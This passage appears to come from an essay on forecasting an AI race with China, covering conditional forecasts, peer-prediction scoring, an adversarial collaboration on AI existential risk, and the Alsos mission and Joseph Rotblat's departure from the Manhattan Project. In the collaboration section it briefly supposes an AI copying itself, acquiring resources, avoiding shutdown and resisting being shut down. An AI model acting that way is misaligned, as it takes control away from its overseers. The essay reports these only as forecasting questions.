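An AI victory raises the same problem. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, and winning has no effect on how China governs in any of them. In 20 of them, China opens up politically, attracts foreign scientists and has a 40 percent chance of winning. In the other 80, it stays closed and has a 20 percent chance. China then wins in 24 futures and is open in 8 of those, or 33 percent. It fails to win in 76 and is open in 12 of those, or 16 percent. An accurate forecaster would report that China is about twice as likely to be open if it wins, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that winning makes China more open.

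Karger and colleagues suggest asking about an immediate change, with everything else held equal. Forecasters could suppose that Chinese laboratories suddenly had models a year ahead of everyone else's, and estimate how that would change the chance of reaching 20 points. This removes the confusion about causes, but nobody can ever check the answers. Even with the ordinary wording, the organizers would have to cancel the question if China never took the lead. If it did, the answer would arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to prevent that lead.

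To get careful answers anyway, Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to look hard for the truth, the best strategy is to look hard for it too. In a randomized experiment on questions that did have answers, people working this way were about as accurate as people scored against the facts. Skilled forecasters then used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

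The method has a weakness that matters for China. A forecaster who has read a revealing article in a language few others know has a reason to ignore it, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all missed it would be only 0.5 percent. But if only intelligence officers can read a document, each forecaster's chance of finding it is close to zero, and a larger team doesn't help.

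### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how far evidence and argument could narrow a similar disagreement among 22 people. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts who had come mostly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

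In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which here means questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's long-term forecasts. The researchers turned the best 33 into quick forecasting questions.

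The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Some of that fall had little to do with the discussions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the new attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

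One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over both possible outcomes, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

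Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues offer several better explanations. The groups wanted different evidence, as the concerned participants would have learned most from progress in alignment research, and the skeptics from new lethal technologies or from AI actually seeking power. They might also have interpreted the same event differently. If an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a technicality. The skeptics also trusted long theoretical arguments less, on AI and well beyond it.

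Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently believe they are more than 10 percent likely to raise that figure to 1 percent later. People who disagree about China's future are often closer together. Persons A and B, who gave liberalization 10 and 60 percent, have more room to move, so a good test question might change their estimates more. The study was also small, and the researchers didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

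Later work is only partly encouraging. In 2022, before the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first 38 answers to come in. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Across all the short-term questions, however, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the results give little reason to place more trust in the people who worried more about AI.

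Experience changes some forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. Most participants in a collaboration between people who fear a Chinese victory and people who don't would probably not switch sides, but they might learn which of the five predictions they actually disagree about.

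### Secrets and intentions

Often the evidence exists but only one government has it. A secret report can persuade the officials who read it, but not critics who aren't allowed to see it. Mateusz recounts the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism of the commission that in 2024 urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. Lovely found that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commissioners may have had reasons they couldn't publish, but nobody else could weigh them. Secrecy can also leave a government mistaken about its own position. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

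Inspectors or spies could in principle uncover a hidden data center, but not what China's leaders would do in ten years with more power than anyone has ever had. The leaders themselves may not know, and other people may be in charge by then. The same applies to leaders in Washington. Dread makes these gaps in the evidence more dangerous, because people tend to accept weaker evidence for an outcome they think would be terrible.

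### The German atomic bomb

In the Second World War, the truth about Germany's atomic bomb program came out before the United States decided to use its own bomb. Allied scientists had good reasons to fear that Germany was ahead. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had done the experiments that revealed nuclear fission while working in Germany in December 1938, and The New York Review of Books also mentions evidence about German heavy water, a material useful in reactors. This fear was the main reason many scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb.

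General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, helped set up a mission called Alsos that followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out what the Germans had done. Its chief scientist was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German program. After reading them, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to having one. Its scientists hadn't built a working reactor.

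Each side hid its work so well that the other could only guess at it. The German authorities decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, but the Allies didn't learn this until more than two years later. Captured German scientists had believed they were far ahead, and Bernstein and Cassidy describe their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt Groves was betraying an ally. He already doubted that the Germans could finish first, but he stayed because he couldn't be sure they wouldn't find a shortcut, as he explained in an interview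 quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. He later asked others who had feared a German bomb why they stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but were afraid for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use what they made. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, adds that as the fear of a German bomb faded, many of the scientists began to fear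 what would happen after the war.

Few of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could have heard his reasons for leaving at the time. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that much of it was false. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he had to pretend that he was leaving only because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

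The claim that Germany might get the bomb first did well on the four tests. People could state it precisely, and the papers found in Strasbourg, eight months before the first test explosion, were strong evidence against it. The project continued anyway because Groves and many others had reasons for building the bomb that didn't depend on Germany. By then the United States had also built the enormous plants that made the explosive material, so finishing the bomb cost much less than starting it had.

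The evidence changed Rotblat's decision, and it might have changed the government's if the Allies had learned the truth in 1942, before they built the plants. This is a single case from a war that was still going on, but it shows that settling a prediction won't always change the decision it had justified, even for people who sincerely gave it as their reason. Anyone who wants to race because China is racing could therefore say now what they would do if they learned that it wasn't. Even Rotblat wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.
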